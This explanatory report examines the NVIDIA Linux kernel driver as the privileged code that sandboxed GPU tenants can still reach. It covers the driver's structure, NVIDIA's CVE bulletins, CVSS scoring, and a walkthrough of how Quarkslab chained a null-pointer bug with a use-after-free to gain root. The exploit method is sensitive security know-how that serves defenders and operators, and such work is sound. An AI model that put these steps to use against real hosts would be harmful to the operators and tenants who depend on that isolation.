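# The NVIDIA kernel driver as the attack surface left open in sandboxed GPU workloads

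## What is the NVIDIA kernel driver, and how does a sandboxed program reach it?

The NVIDIA kernel driver is the software that Linux uses to control an NVIDIA graphics processing unit (GPU). It consists of modules that Linux loads into its kernel, the core of the operating system, where they run with full control of the machine. Any program that trains a machine-learning model or runs a simulation on an NVIDIA GPU depends on these modules and reaches them through special files in the directory /dev.

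Cloud companies and other operators often run such programs for people they have no reason to trust. A *tenant* is a customer or program whose code runs on the operator's machine but which the operator does not trust. The *host* is the physical machine and the operating system kernel that controls it. Operators normally sandbox a tenant to cut it off from the host's files, network and other programs. But a tenant can't use the GPU without the GPU's device files, so the operator has to pass those files into the sandbox, and through them the tenant can reach a very large body of privileged code.

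Chang (2017), writing for Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, described graphics drivers as a large and promising target for attackers trying to escape a sandbox from a process with GPU access, such as Chrome's GPU process. Chang found 16 vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's Windows driver as a part-time project.

### Why a flaw in a kernel module can cost the whole host

A processor runs code at different levels of privilege. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where each has its own memory and cannot access the hardware directly. The kernel runs in kernel mode, where code can read and write all of the machine's memory and operate every device. A program that needs something from outside its own memory, such as a file, makes a *system call*. The processor switches to kernel mode, the kernel checks the request and carries it out, and control returns to the program. A driver is the part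 of the kernel that operates one kind of device.

All Linux drivers share one address space with the rest of the kernel, so a mistake in one can damage any part of the kernel. Suppose a driver accepts a length from a program's request without checking it and writes past the end of a buffer. In user mode this mistake would harm only the process that made it, but in the kernel it may overwrite the record of which user owns a process. An attacker who can control the write can then become root, the administrator with power over the whole system. A container can't stop the attacker at that point, because the attacker now controls the kernel that enforces the container's limits.

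In 2025, the French security company Quarkslab combined two memory errors in NVIDIA's Linux kernel modules to let an unprivileged local process read and write kernel memory. Many driver flaws only cause a crash, but that is still serious on a machine that several tenants share.

### The layers between an application and the GPU

A GPU application is usually written with CUDA, NVIDIA's interface for running general computations on a GPU. It calls NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, which rely on a closed-source user-space driver to turn a call such as "copy this array" into hardware commands. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, explain that the user-space driver handles most requests itself and forwards to the kernel driver only those that need operating-system privileges, such as setting up a memory mapping.

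Everything described so far runs in the tenant's own process with the tenant's privileges, so a hostile tenant can ignore it. The kernel modules are designed to receive requests from NVIDIA's libraries, but Quarkslab points out that the header files in NVIDIA's public repository are enough to build requests by hand. A tenant who does this bypasses any check that exists only in the CUDA libraries.

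Next come the device files. Opening one connects a program to a driver instead of to data on a disk. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), a design document for a sandbox that Google develops, names the ones that a CUDA program needs:

- /dev/nvidiactl, for requests to the driver as a whole;
- /dev/nvidia0, /dev/nvidia1 and so on, one for each GPU;
- /dev/nvidia-uvm, for memory that the CPU and GPU share.

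A CUDA program also reads driver settings from a read-only file under /proc. Creating device files requires root privileges, so on an ordinary machine a small NVIDIA helper program, nvidia-modprobe, runs as root to create them for CUDA programs.

NVIDIA's *Kernel Modules* lists five kernel modules behind the device files. The main one, nvidia.ko, handles requests on /dev/nvidiactl and each GPU's device file, and nvidia-uvm.ko handles requests on /dev/nvidia-uvm. Two others, nvidia-modeset.ko and nvidia-drm.ko, drive displays, and nvidia-peermem.ko lets other devices, such as network adapters, exchange data directly with GPU memory. A tenant who only runs computations doesn't need the display modules' device files, so an operator can leave them out of the sandbox, but the tenant still needs the first two modules. NVIDIA has published their source since 2022 and also ships a proprietary build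 for some GPUs. NVIDIA says both builds come from the same underlying code and that the user-space part is identical.

According to *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the kernel driver allocates GPU memory, switches the GPU between programs and builds the GPU's page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations. Each program on the GPU has its own set of tables. An entry can point to the GPU's own memory or to the host's main memory, so the tables determine how much of either a tenant's GPU code can access. When two tenants share a GPU, the driver is the software that isolates them from each other.

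Some of the driver's work now happens on the *GPU System Processor* (GSP), a small processor on the card that runs closed firmware from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* explains that the GSP takes over initialization and management tasks that the driver traditionally performed on the CPU, and that the driver uses it by default on every GPU that has one. The firmware comes with the driver, and the two exchange messages while the machine runs. The lowest layer is the GPU hardware itself, which includes the compute units, the engines that copy data, and a memory management unit that applies the page tables to each memory access.

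### What a program can ask of the driver

Most requests use *ioctl*, a system call for device-specific operations that don't fit the standard read and write calls. The kernel itself interprets almost none of the request. It passes the driver a request number and a pointer, often to a data structure. The driver must then fetch the structure from the tenant's memory, follow any pointers inside it and check whether the values make sense. Each kind of request has its own structure, so each needs its own checks.

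In nvidia.ko, a short piece of code answers a few simple requests and passes most of them to the *resource manager*, the largest part of the driver's logic. The resource manager represents everything as objects, including GPUs, blocks of memory, address spaces and queues of work. Objects belong to classes and form a tree, and programs refer to them by number. Open-IOV, a community documentation project, compares creating an object to calling a constructor in an object-oriented language. The program supplies its client number, the parent object, a number for the new object, and the class it wants. Many classes also take a structure of parameters, whose layout depends on the class.

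The driver holds a table of these classes. In a copy in the DragonFly BSD operating system's source browser, each entry lists an object's allowed parents, its parameters and the access rights the caller needs. Some entries have a flag that lets unprivileged callers create the object. By default, according to gVisor's document, the driver also stops a program that has opened /dev/nvidiactl from using objects that belong to a different opening of the file. The driver's own code enforces both rules, so they hold only if that code is correct.

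Once an object exists, a program can send it control commands, such as a request for the GPU's name or an instruction to start scheduling a queue. All control commands travel inside a single ioctl, which gVisor's document calls "essentially another level of ioctls". This nesting makes a tenant harder to restrict. Linux can filter system calls before they reach a driver, but the filter can check only the outer request number. It cannot read the command, which is in a structure in memory. A third operation frees objects, and the driver has to make sure that nothing still refers to the memory it releases.

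The nvidia-uvm.ko module implements *Unified Virtual Memory* (UVM), which gives the CPU and GPU one address space, so a program can use the same pointer in code on either processor. The module moves pages, the fixed-size blocks in which computers manage memory, between main memory and GPU memory. If the GPU accesses a page that is in main memory, it raises a page fault, and the module copies the page to GPU memory. If the CPU then accesses that page, the module moves it back. When GPU memory fills up, the module evicts the pages that have gone unused the longest.

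UVM has its own ioctls for registering a GPU or an address space and for mapping memory. A tenant can also make the module run without any system call, by touching memory from GPU code, and a sandbox that watches system calls can't detect this. gVisor's document lists UVM's device file, /dev/nvidia-uvm, as required, even though it found little use of unified memory in performance-sensitive code and only one non-test use in the machine-learning library PyTorch. Yan and colleagues report that NVIDIA's user-space driver relies on UVM internally, whatever kind of memory the application asked for, so that the addresses in its GPU commands match those of the process, which is probably why the file is required.

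The remaining kind of request is *memory mapping*, which makes a piece of GPU memory, or a GPU control register, appear at an address inside the program. The program first opens a device file for the mapping. It then sends an ioctl through a device file it had already opened, naming the memory object it wants, and the driver attaches a description of the mapping to the newly opened file. Finally, the program calls mmap, the standard Linux system call for mappings, on the new file. A mistake in the driver's bookkeeping between the ioctl and the mmap call could expose someone else's memory to the tenant. A program can also give the driver an address in its own memory, and the driver holds those pages in place so that the GPU can use them.

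### One small program, step by step

A program might, for example, add two arrays of numbers on the GPU. In CUDA, the function that does the addition is called a "kernel", but it is unrelated to the operating system kernel, so this section uses "GPU function" instead.

| Step | What happens | Where the request goes |
|---|---|---|
| Open the device | The CUDA library opens the device files and checks that its version matches the driver's | Host kernel |
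| Describe the GPU | It creates objects for the client, the GPU and an address space, and asks about the GPU's features | Host kernel |
| Prepare shared memory | It registers the GPU and the address space with UVM | Host kernel |
| Create a work queue | It creates a channel, NVIDIA's name for a queue with its own state, and maps the queue into the program | Host kernel |
| Allocate the arrays | The driver reserves GPU memory and fills in page tables | Host kernel |
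| Copy the input | The library writes copy commands into mapped memory | Straight to the GPU |
| Launch the GPU function | The library writes launch commands into mapped memory | Straight to the GPU |
| Wait for the result | The library watches a memory location that the GPU will write to | Straight to the GPU |
| Free and close | The driver destroys the objects and releases the memory | Host kernel |

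A program can submit work to the GPU without going through the kernel driver each time. The library first writes its commands into a *pushbuffer*. It then adds an entry with their address and length to a ring-shaped queue, the GPFIFO, and advances a counter that marks the end of the queue. Finally, it writes the channel's number to a GPU register, the *doorbell*, to signal that work is waiting. The GPU fetches the entry, reads the commands and passes them to the engine that will execute them. The buffers, the counter and the doorbell are all mapped into the program, so the library can submit work using only ordinary memory writes.

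Copies work in much the same way. On an NVIDIA A40 with CUDA 13.0, Yan and colleagues found that the library places the data in the pushbuffer when a copy to the GPU is smaller than 24 KiB. For larger copies, the pushbuffer holds only the source and destination addresses, and a dedicated copy engine moves the data. To detect when the work is done, the library appends a command that makes the GPU write a chosen value to memory, then waits for that value to appear. A program can instead request an event from the driver and sleep until it arrives, but this requires going through the kernel again.

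NVIDIA designed it this way because switching into the kernel for every launch would be slow. Yan and colleagues timed the launch of a chain of 2,000 small GPU functions, which CUDA can prepare in advance as a single graph. The launch took the CPU 5.9 microseconds and required only one write to the doorbell. The same design made the commands hard to study. To see them, the researchers had to modify the kernel driver and set a hardware watchpoint, a processor debugging feature that halts a program when it writes to a particular address.

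A sandbox can inspect or refuse the requests that set up a channel, but once the mappings exist it can no longer observe what the tenant runs, just as those researchers couldn't before they changed the driver. From then on, only the page tables that the driver built and the hardware that enforces them limit the tenant's GPU code.

### How much code is there?

Debian, a Linux distribution that packages the published modules, counts 1,149,014 lines of C and 23,369 lines of C++ in version 555.58.02. The total has been growing. Version 535.261.03, from the older 535 series, has 1,033,792 lines of C, about a tenth fewer. Version 555.58.02 is itself no longer current, as users on NVIDIA's support forum were discussing 620-series releases in late November 2026.

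These figures are a poor measure of what a tenant can reach. They cover all the modules, including display code, and count the script-generated code that implements the class hierarchy. They also leave out the GSP's closed firmware, which handles some of the work that requests trigger.

Counting requests gets closer to the point. For gVisor's document, the developers recorded what a minimal CUDA workload asked of the driver on one virtual machine in 2023:

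| Kind of request | Number the workload used |
|---|---|
| ioctls to nvidia.ko | 14 |
| Control commands inside one of those ioctls | 55 |
| Classes of object created | 13 |
| ioctls to nvidia-uvm.ko | 10 |

The full set of control commands is certainly larger than 55, since different GPUs and more complex programs need others. Searching the published source would not settle the total, because the developers could find no implementation there for nine of the 55. They suspected that these existed only in the proprietary build or were well hidden.

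The list also shows how little room an operator has to refuse requests. One of the ten UVM requests on it maps memory from nvidia.ko into the unified address space. Two years later, Quarkslab found a memory error, the first of two it reported, in the code that handles this request. Blocking the request would have protected an operator from that error, but even the simplest CUDA program would then have failed.

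### Sandboxes and where they place the barrier

Operators have three main kinds of sandbox to choose from.

A *container* is a group of ordinary processes that can see only the files, processes and network connections the host kernel exposes to them. The kernel can also refuse some of their system calls, but the programs still call it directly. To give a container a GPU, operators generally use NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which adds the device files and matching libraries to the container.

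A *user-space kernel* is a program that handles a tenant's system calls itself, so that few reach the host kernel. The best-known example is gVisor, which reimplements much of the Linux kernel in Go and runs as a restricted process on the host. When a tenant's program opens a file or starts a thread, gVisor handles the request. But gVisor has no GPU driver of its own, so it forwards the GPU requests it supports to the driver in the host kernel.

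A *virtual machine* has its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel. A hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, uses processor features to confine the guest to its own share of memory. If the operator gives the guest a whole physical GPU, an arrangement called *passthrough*, the guest can load the NVIDIA driver itself. Passthrough is typical in the confidential-computing systems that *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) examines.

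Whether any of these is good enough depends on the attacker. Lin and colleagues assume someone who can run ordinary CUDA code, either on a workstation or in one of several containers that share a GPU. The threat model here is slightly broader. The attacker can run any program inside the sandbox and any code on the GPU, and can send malformed requests through every device file the operator has passed in, but has no administrator rights on the host and no physical access to it. The attacker could be a paying customer or someone who has broken into a customer's program. Their goal may be to control the host, to get another tenant's data from GPU memory, or just to crash the machine.

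The useful measure of a sandbox against such an attacker is its *residual attack surface*, which is the privileged code that a tenant can still send input to from inside the sandbox. A good sandbox for ordinary programs shrinks this to a small part of the host kernel. Adding a GPU puts the NVIDIA driver back into that surface, unless the operator moves the driver into a virtual machine with the tenant. A *barrier above the driver* isolates the tenant from a driver that runs in the host kernel. A *barrier below the driver* isolates the host from a virtual machine that holds both the tenant and the driver.

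```
BARRIER ABOVE THE DRIVER         BARRIER BELOW THE DRIVER
(container, gVisor)              (virtual machine with passthrough)

tenant's program                 tenant's program
        |                                |
=== sandbox boundary ===         NVIDIA driver in guest kernel
        |                                |
NVIDIA driver in host kernel     === virtual machine boundary ===
        |                                |
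       GPU                       host hypervisor, and the GPU
```

On the left, every tenant on the machine sends requests to the same copy of the driver, and a tenant who takes control of it through a flaw also controls the host. On the right, the same flaw gives the attacker control of only a guest kernel, which the customer already administers in many clouds. To reach the host, the attacker needs a second flaw, either in the hypervisor or in how the host handles the GPU. But an attacker who controls the guest kernel can also program the GPU directly, without the driver's permission.

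## What does the driver's record of published vulnerabilities show?

Where an operator puts the barrier matters only if the driver has flaws that a tenant can use. Researchers have been publishing such flaws since at least 2012, and NVIDIA now announces new ones several times a year. These announcements are good evidence of the kinds of mistake the driver contains, but much weaker evidence of how many remain, because the number found depends on how hard people look.

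### From one device file to regular bulletins

In 2012, an anonymous researcher released a program that let ordinary users of a Linux machine with an NVIDIA card become root. Bitdefender's *NVIDIA driver bug grants arbitrary root access to local users* explains that the device file /dev/nvidia0 let a program move a window through which it could read and write part of the machine's memory. The driver didn't stop the program from moving that window over the kernel's memory. The researcher had told NVIDIA about the flaw in late June and received no response.

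A closely related mistake turned up in 2016 as CVE-2016-7382 (a *CVE* number publicly identifies one vulnerability). According to Vulners' *CVE-2016-7382*, a handler in the driver's kernel code lacked a permission check, which could give users access to any physical memory. The flaw affected both Windows and Linux, as many later ones have. Chang's 16 findings in the Windows driver, published in 2017, are therefore relevant to Linux operators too, although a flaw in one driver isn't always present in the other.

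Two flaws from 2021 were in the code that receives requests from programs. GCVE (2021), a public vulnerability database, describes CVE-2021-1052 as a flaw that let ordinary programs call old privileged functions. It describes CVE-2021-1090 as a flaw in a handler for "control calls" that could read or write past the end of a buffer. If these are the control commands that travel inside a single ioctl, as the name suggests, a Linux system-call filter could not have blocked the faulty one without blocking the others.

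NVIDIA keeps a list of its security bulletins and the CVEs in each. Adding up the entries for the display driver, the product that includes the kernel modules, gives these totals:

| Year | Display-driver bulletins | CVEs listed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 | 25 |
| 2020 | 3 | 28 |
| 2021 | 4 | 53 |
| 2022 | 4 | 58 |
| 2023 | 3 | 32 |
| 2024 | 4 | 27 |

The totals include flaws in *vGPU*, NVIDIA's system for sharing one GPU among virtual machines, because NVIDIA announces them in the same bulletins. The totals also count a few flaws twice, such as CVE-2022-34671, which appears in the bulletins of both November 2022 and June 2023.

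### The bulletins since October 2025

| Date | Flaws | What they affect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2025 | 9 | Windows, Linux and vGPU, with 6 in the Linux driver |
| 28 January 2026 | At least 5 | 3 in Windows software, 1 in a Linux kernel module, 1 in vGPU |
| 19 May 2026 | Probably 15 | Windows, Linux and vGPU |
| 30 September 2026 | 114 | 98 in the display driver, 16 in vGPU |
| 7 December 2026 | 1 | The Linux kernel driver |

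For October 2025, heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* counted nine flaws, five of them rated high. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Linux GPU Display Driver* (2025) listed the six that affect Linux, including CVE-2025-23280 and CVE-2025-23300, which Quarkslab combined into an attack.

The January figure is a minimum. eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* covered two flaws in the Windows driver and one in the Linux kernel module. *NVIDIA Product Security*, an unofficial and partial copy of NVIDIA's bulletins, lists two more, one in a Windows audio driver and one in vGPU.

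The better count of flaws for May is 15, from Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026). TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* gives 14, but it also gives the wrong driver versions for the fixes, compared with NVIDIA's own CVE records. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) lists eleven CVE numbers, and separate database entries from the same days add CVE-2026-24193, CVE-2026-24198 and CVE-2026-24199. The fifteenth is probably CVE-2026-24182. TechRadar reports that NVIDIA thanked the security company Binarly for reporting some of the May flaws, and CVE-2026-24182 is the only 2026 flaw that NVIDIA credits to Binarly's research team on its acknowledgements page.

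The September bulletin was far larger than any before it, with almost twice as many flaws as all four 2022 bulletins combined. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) counted 114 flaws, including 98 in the display driver. NVIDIA rated 63 of the driver flaws high, 35 medium and none critical. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) gave overall totals of one critical, 76 high and 37 medium. Subtracting the driver flaws leaves one critical (CVE-2026-47574), 13 high and two medium, which matches the 16 vGPU flaws that HardverFokusz.hu reported.

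NVIDIA then published a bulletin on 7 December for one flaw, CVE-2026-65152. *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber* (Schock, 2026), an article written with AI tools for a German smart-home site, summarizes the bulletin. The Linux kernel driver checks permissions incorrectly, so a process without administrator rights can use the GPU's device files to change memory that should be read-only. NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and credited Eric Daniels of Modal, a company that rents out GPU computing. Schock also mentions NvRoot and ForgePtr, two flaws in the open kernel modules that researchers had disclosed in November.

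### What kinds of mistake recur

A *use after free* happens when code keeps using memory after releasing it. By then the kernel may have put something else there, and an attacker who controls the new contents may control what the code does next. The most severe flaw in the May bulletin, CVE-2026-24187, is a use after free. MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, published NVIDIA's record of the flaw as *CVE-2026-24187* (2026), which lists Linux as the affected system.

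In a *race condition*, the outcome depends on which of two operations happens first. *CVE-2026-24199 Detail*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes one that arises when the compiler or processor reorders memory instructions. stack.watch's *NVIDIA Display Driver Linux Kernel Module Race Condition DoS* (2026) adds that ordinary users can trigger it, though with difficulty, and that it threatens only the machine's availability. According to *Security Bulletin* (2025), a partial copy of NVIDIA's October text, NVIDIA described another flaw as a race condition but classified it as a double free, which means releasing the same memory twice. Both labels can be correct, because two operations that run at the wrong moment may each release the memory.

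An *out-of-bounds access* reads or writes beyond the memory the code should use. CVE-2026-24193 is an out-of-bounds write that secualive.jp's *NVIDIAのgpu display driverにおける境界外書き込みに関する脆弱性* (2026) lists for both Windows and Linux.

A *missing or faulty permission check* lets the driver carry out a valid operation for someone who has no right to it. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-24190* (2026), NVIDIA reports a flaw in the kernel layer that gives users improper access to GPU resources. stack.watch's *Privilege Escalation via Improper Permission in NVIDIA Display Driver (Linux)* (2026) describes another flaw, CVE-2026-24194, in a kernel request handler. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its score as 7.8 in *CVE-2026-24194* (2026).

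| Flaw | Type | Who can trigger it | Worst result listed | Does the description place it in the kernel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24187 | Use after free | Ordinary user | Code execution | No |
| CVE-2026-24199 | Race condition | Ordinary user | Denial of service | Yes |
| CVE-2026-24198 | Race condition | Privileged user | Data leak or tampering | No |
| CVE-2026-24193 | Out-of-bounds write | Ordinary user | Code execution | No |
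| CVE-2026-24190 | Missing permission check | Ordinary user | Code execution | Yes |
| CVE-2026-24194 | Mishandled permissions | Ordinary user | Code execution | Yes |
| CVE-2026-65152 | Faulty permission check | Ordinary process with GPU access | Code execution | Yes |

Only CVE-2026-24198 requires more than an ordinary account, so a tenant who can open the GPU's device files may meet the conditions for exploiting the other six. However, NVIDIA lists GPU device access as a requirement only for CVE-2026-65152, and the other flaws might depend on a device file that the operator has left out of the sandbox.

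Two more flaws in the May bulletin were in the Unified Virtual Memory module, and TechRadar reports that neither needs elevated permissions. NVD's *CVE-2026-24195* describes one of them as improper input validation that could lead to denial of service. Of all the May flaws, these are the most clearly reachable from a sandbox, because every CUDA program needs the module's device file. They can crash the machine, but NVIDIA does not list taking control of it as a possible result.

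The permission flaws have the longest history. The 2012 attack depended on a missing restriction, CVE-2016-7382 on a missing check, and CVE-2021-1052 on privileged functions that anyone could call. Tools that detect memory corruption may miss such flaws, because the driver can give a tenant too much access without corrupting memory. Rewriting the same logic in a memory-safe language wouldn't necessarily fix them.

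### How a flaw scores 7.8 or 8.8

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns eight judgements about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. NVIDIA uses version 3.1 to score its own flaws, and gave CVE-2026-24187 an 8.8 and CVE-2026-24190 a 7.8. In both cases, an attacker needs local access and an ordinary account, the attack isn't complex, and nobody else has to do anything. The possible harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high. The judgements differ only in *scope*, which NVIDIA marked as changed for CVE-2026-24187 and unchanged for CVE-2026-24190.

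The calculation starts with the harm. Each "high" has a weight of 0.56, and together the three give 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.9148. The rest depends on the scope:

| Step | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873 | 7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.048 |
| Exploitability | 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.835 | 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 2.012 |
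| Sum | 7.708 | 8.060 |
| Multiplier | None | 8.060 × 1.08 = 8.705 |
| Score, rounded up | 7.8 | 8.8 |

In the exploitability row, 0.55 stands for local access, 0.77 for low complexity and 0.85 for an attack that requires no action by another user. The remaining factor stands for the need for an ordinary account. It is 0.62, or 0.68 when the scope changes, because CVSS then counts that need as a slightly smaller obstacle. About two-thirds of the difference between the scores comes from the fixed multiplier.

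"Scope changed" means a flaw in a component under one security authority can harm something under another. A security authority is whatever decides what a component may access, such as a kernel for its processes or a hypervisor for its virtual machines. The usual example is a guest that uses a flaw to control its host. Analysts normally score the scope as unchanged when a local user takes over a kernel through a faulty driver, because the driver and everything the attacker gains are under the same kernel.

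This makes a score of 7.8 less reassuring than it looks. CVE-2016-7382 scored 7.8 with unchanged scope, yet it could expose all of a machine's physical memory. If the tenant is in a container, a flaw like that can compromise the whole host. If the tenant is in a virtual machine, changed scope matters more to the operator, because a flaw with changed scope might cross the boundary around the guest.

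NVIDIA's record for CVE-2026-24187 marks the scope as changed but doesn't name the boundary. Unlike the record for CVE-2026-24190, it lists the Virtual GPU Manager, the part of vGPU that runs on the host, among the affected products. NVIDIA may have had an escape from a virtual machine in mind, but the listing could also mean only that the Virtual GPU Manager and the driver share the faulty code. An older NVIDIA bulletin, copied by Vulners, marks the scope as changed even for a flood of GPU interrupts that could only cause denial of service. A changed scope therefore doesn't show that an attacker can control anything beyond the boundary, or that anyone has tried.

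CVE-2026-65152 raises a similar question. A local flaw that needs an ordinary account can't score more than 7.8 with unchanged scope, so NVIDIA must have marked its scope as changed. Schock writes that the read-only memory is shared with the "host", which in virtualization would mean the machine underneath the guest. But in GPU programming, "host memory" usually means the CPU's main memory, and a process can alter that memory without leaving a virtual machine.

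### One flaw, several severities

Ratings also vary with the kind of machine the assessor has in mind. Cybersecurity Help rated all 15 flaws in the May bulletin low, while NVIDIA rated most of them high. OSG also rated the bulletin high in *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), an advisory for operators of shared research computers, and considered the Linux driver flaws the most relevant part.

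All of the May flaws that Cybersecurity Help lists require local access. This is a real obstacle on a personal computer, where an attacker first has to get a program onto the machine, but a cloud tenant can already run programs there. In the older bulletin copied by Vulners, NVIDIA warns that its assessments average the risk across many installed systems and may not fit a particular one. The risk is well above that average for an operator who runs strangers' code.

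The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted that it knew of no exploitation of CVE-2026-24187 or CVE-2026-24190, but it dated both notes 26 May 2026, the day NVIDIA published the records. Schock found no information on whether anyone had exploited CVE-2026-65152.

### Why more CVEs need not mean a worse driver

The annual totals almost doubled from 2020 to 2021 and then fell by more than half from 2022 to 2024. Changes in how closely researchers examined the driver explain this pattern better than changes in its quality. The driver is unlikely to have become twice as bad and then twice as good within four years, while its code kept growing. NVIDIA's acknowledgements credit Piotr Bania of the security group Cisco Talos with five of the eight flaws in the October 2024 bulletin, and Thierry Doré of Quarkslab with four of the 13 in August 2022. Both bulletins would have been much shorter if these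 two people had been working on another company's product.

NVIDIA names external finders for only four of the 29 flaws in its November 2022 bulletin, and for seven of the flaws from May 2026, of which there are probably 15. Its own staff may have found many of the others. NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research team reported all 20 flaws in a December 2022 bulletin on its DGX servers. The number of CVEs can also change when a company divides its fixes into CVEs differently, even if the code stays the same.

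Any of these could explain the 98 driver flaws in September, and so could AI tools. Neither Security NEXT nor HardverFokusz.hu names a finder, and NVIDIA's acknowledgements page, as of August 2026, does not cover the batch. On that page, NVIDIA credits the Atuin Automated Vulnerability Discovery Engine and researchers at Tencent's Xuanwu Lab for CVE-2025-33250, and thanks an AI testing agent from the security company Wiz. Nothing public connects either tool to the September bulletin, so it is still unknown who or what found those flaws.

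The mix of products also makes the risk on a Linux host hard to measure. The total includes an October 2025 flaw in how the driver loads DLLs (Windows library files), which does not affect a Linux tenant. The flaw scored 8.2, according to the UAE Cyber Security Council. Security NEXT reports that the September flaws were in the kernel layers of the Windows and Linux drivers, in firmware and elsewhere, but gives no figure for each. Dividing 98 by the driver's million or so lines of code would therefore produce a meaningless rate.

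Comparing the driver with AMD's or Intel's GPU drivers would require counts of the same components made under the same rules, and no such figures seem to exist. A comparison with the Linux kernel would be even less reliable. Since 2024, the kernel's developers have issued their own CVEs, assigning one to almost any fix that might affect security, while NVIDIA's policy may be narrower. NVIDIA's count could be lower simply because it assigns fewer CVEs per fix.

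NVIDIA's descriptions are also too short to show which flaws a sandboxed tenant could reach. One 2023 entry in NVD describes a vulnerability in "the kernel mode layer handler" and its possible effects, without naming the type of mistake, the device file or the request involved. An operator would need to know at least the device file and the request to tell whether a sandbox already blocks the flaw. NVIDIA announced that from 1 October 2026 it would publish new bulletins only on GitHub and keep them available through its website. The bulletins would be in formats that software can read more easily, which should help people count and sort them. Researchers still have to find the faulty code and try to reach it from inside a sandbox to learn whether a tenant can use a flaw.

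## How have driver flaws been turned into attacks?

It takes a working attack to show whether a tenant can use a flaw, and three cases since October 2025 show what such attacks can reach. Quarkslab took over a laptop from an ordinary process. Two IBM researchers escaped from a container on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Unknown attackers then broke into NHN Cloud, a South Korean provider, which blames flaws in NVIDIA's driver. Less is public about the cases that come closer to a real attack on an operator. Quarkslab published its full exploit, while NHN Cloud has not named the flaws.

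### Two bugs that looked minor

Quarkslab found two flaws while manually probing the parts of the driver that allocate and manage memory. One of them, CVE-2025-23300, is in the request that maps memory from nvidia.ko into UVM's unified address space. For each block of memory, the driver keeps a record with a pointer to the GPU that the block belongs to. Some blocks belong to no GPU, so their pointer is *null* (it points to nothing). The code that handles the request didn't check whether the block had a GPU before following the pointer.

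When kernel code follows a null pointer, Linux normally raises an *oops*, which kills the current task and lets the rest of the system continue. Null pointers used to be more dangerous because a program could put its own data at address zero, where a null pointer leads, and the kernel would use that data. Linux now normally prevents ordinary programs from doing this, so the flaw seemed to let an attacker kill only the process that sent the request.

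The other flaw, CVE-2025-23280, is in how nvidia.ko tracks the threads running its code. At the start of many operations, the driver puts a short record of the current thread on that thread's kernel stack, the scratch memory that the kernel gives each thread. It links the record into a tree that all threads share, then unlinks it when the operation ends. This is safe only if every operation finishes. If a thread dies partway through, a modern Linux kernel frees its stack, but the tree still contains a pointer to the record. Following this *dangling pointer* is a use after free.

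This flaw is also easy to dismiss. The driver's code always links and unlinks the record as a pair, so a reviewer reading each function will find nothing missing. The pointer dangles only if something kills the task between the two steps. During the disclosure, NVIDIA told Quarkslab that fixing the null pointer bug would make the use-after-free unreachable.

Dereferencing the null pointer kills the task after the driver has linked the record into the tree but before the driver has removed it. The next time any program opens a GPU's device file, the driver goes through the tree and follows the pointer to the dead task's stack.

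### From a dangling pointer to root

To exploit the dangling pointer, Quarkslab got the kernel to reuse the dead task's stack for a buffer that the attacking process could also read and write. The process could then replace the old record with its own entries. When the driver adds a record, it rearranges the tree of records without checking the pointers in it, so it wrote to kernel addresses that the process had chosen.

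Linux has several defences that are meant to make this kind of attack difficult:

| Defence | Why it did not stop the attack |
|---|---|
| Linux shifts the position of data on the kernel stack at every system call | The process could see in the shared buffer where the driver had written |
| Linux loads the kernel at a random address | The address has only 9 bits of randomness, or 512 possibilities, so the process could test them all |
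| The kernel's build process scrambles the layout of some sensitive structures | Ubuntu publishes debugging files for its kernels, and these show the layout |

All three defences depend on the attacker not knowing where things are. They slow down an attacker who has to guess without seeing the result, but here the process could check its guesses.

The exploit let a process that started with no special privileges read and write any kernel memory. To demonstrate this, Quarkslab had the process change its own owner to root and open a root shell. The exploit also depended on the laptop's webcam driver, which supplied the shared buffer and which a sandbox without a camera would have blocked.

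### How much of this applies to a cloud server?

Quarkslab tested the exploit on a laptop rather than a data centre server. The laptop, a ThinkPad P14s with an NVIDIA T550 GPU, ran Ubuntu 24.04, Linux 6.11 and the open build of driver 570.86.15. The attacking process ran directly on the machine, without a container.

The exploit is also fragile because it depends on the kernel placing several blocks of memory next to each other. Any other program that starts a process or calls the driver at the wrong time can disrupt this layout. Quarkslab expects the exploit to fail most of the time on a system under constant heavy load, as shared GPU servers usually are. Parts of the exploit also have to match the exact kernel and driver builds, but a cloud operator may run the same builds on thousands of machines, in which case an attacker would have to do that work only once.

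A successful attack also leaves the driver mostly unusable. The task that dies still holds several of the driver's locks, so most later calls to the driver wait forever. Quarkslab thinks an attacker with write access to the kernel could release the locks, but did not test this. If the locks stay held, other tenants' GPU programs on the same host will soon stall, and the operator will probably investigate.

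The stuck locks also made CVE-2025-23300 more serious than it looked. A tenant who could send the faulty request could have stopped the driver for everyone on the host, probably until the operator restarted the machine, without using the second flaw. Setting Linux to halt after any oops would have stopped Quarkslab's exploit before the use-after-free, but the same tenant could then have brought down the whole machine with one request.

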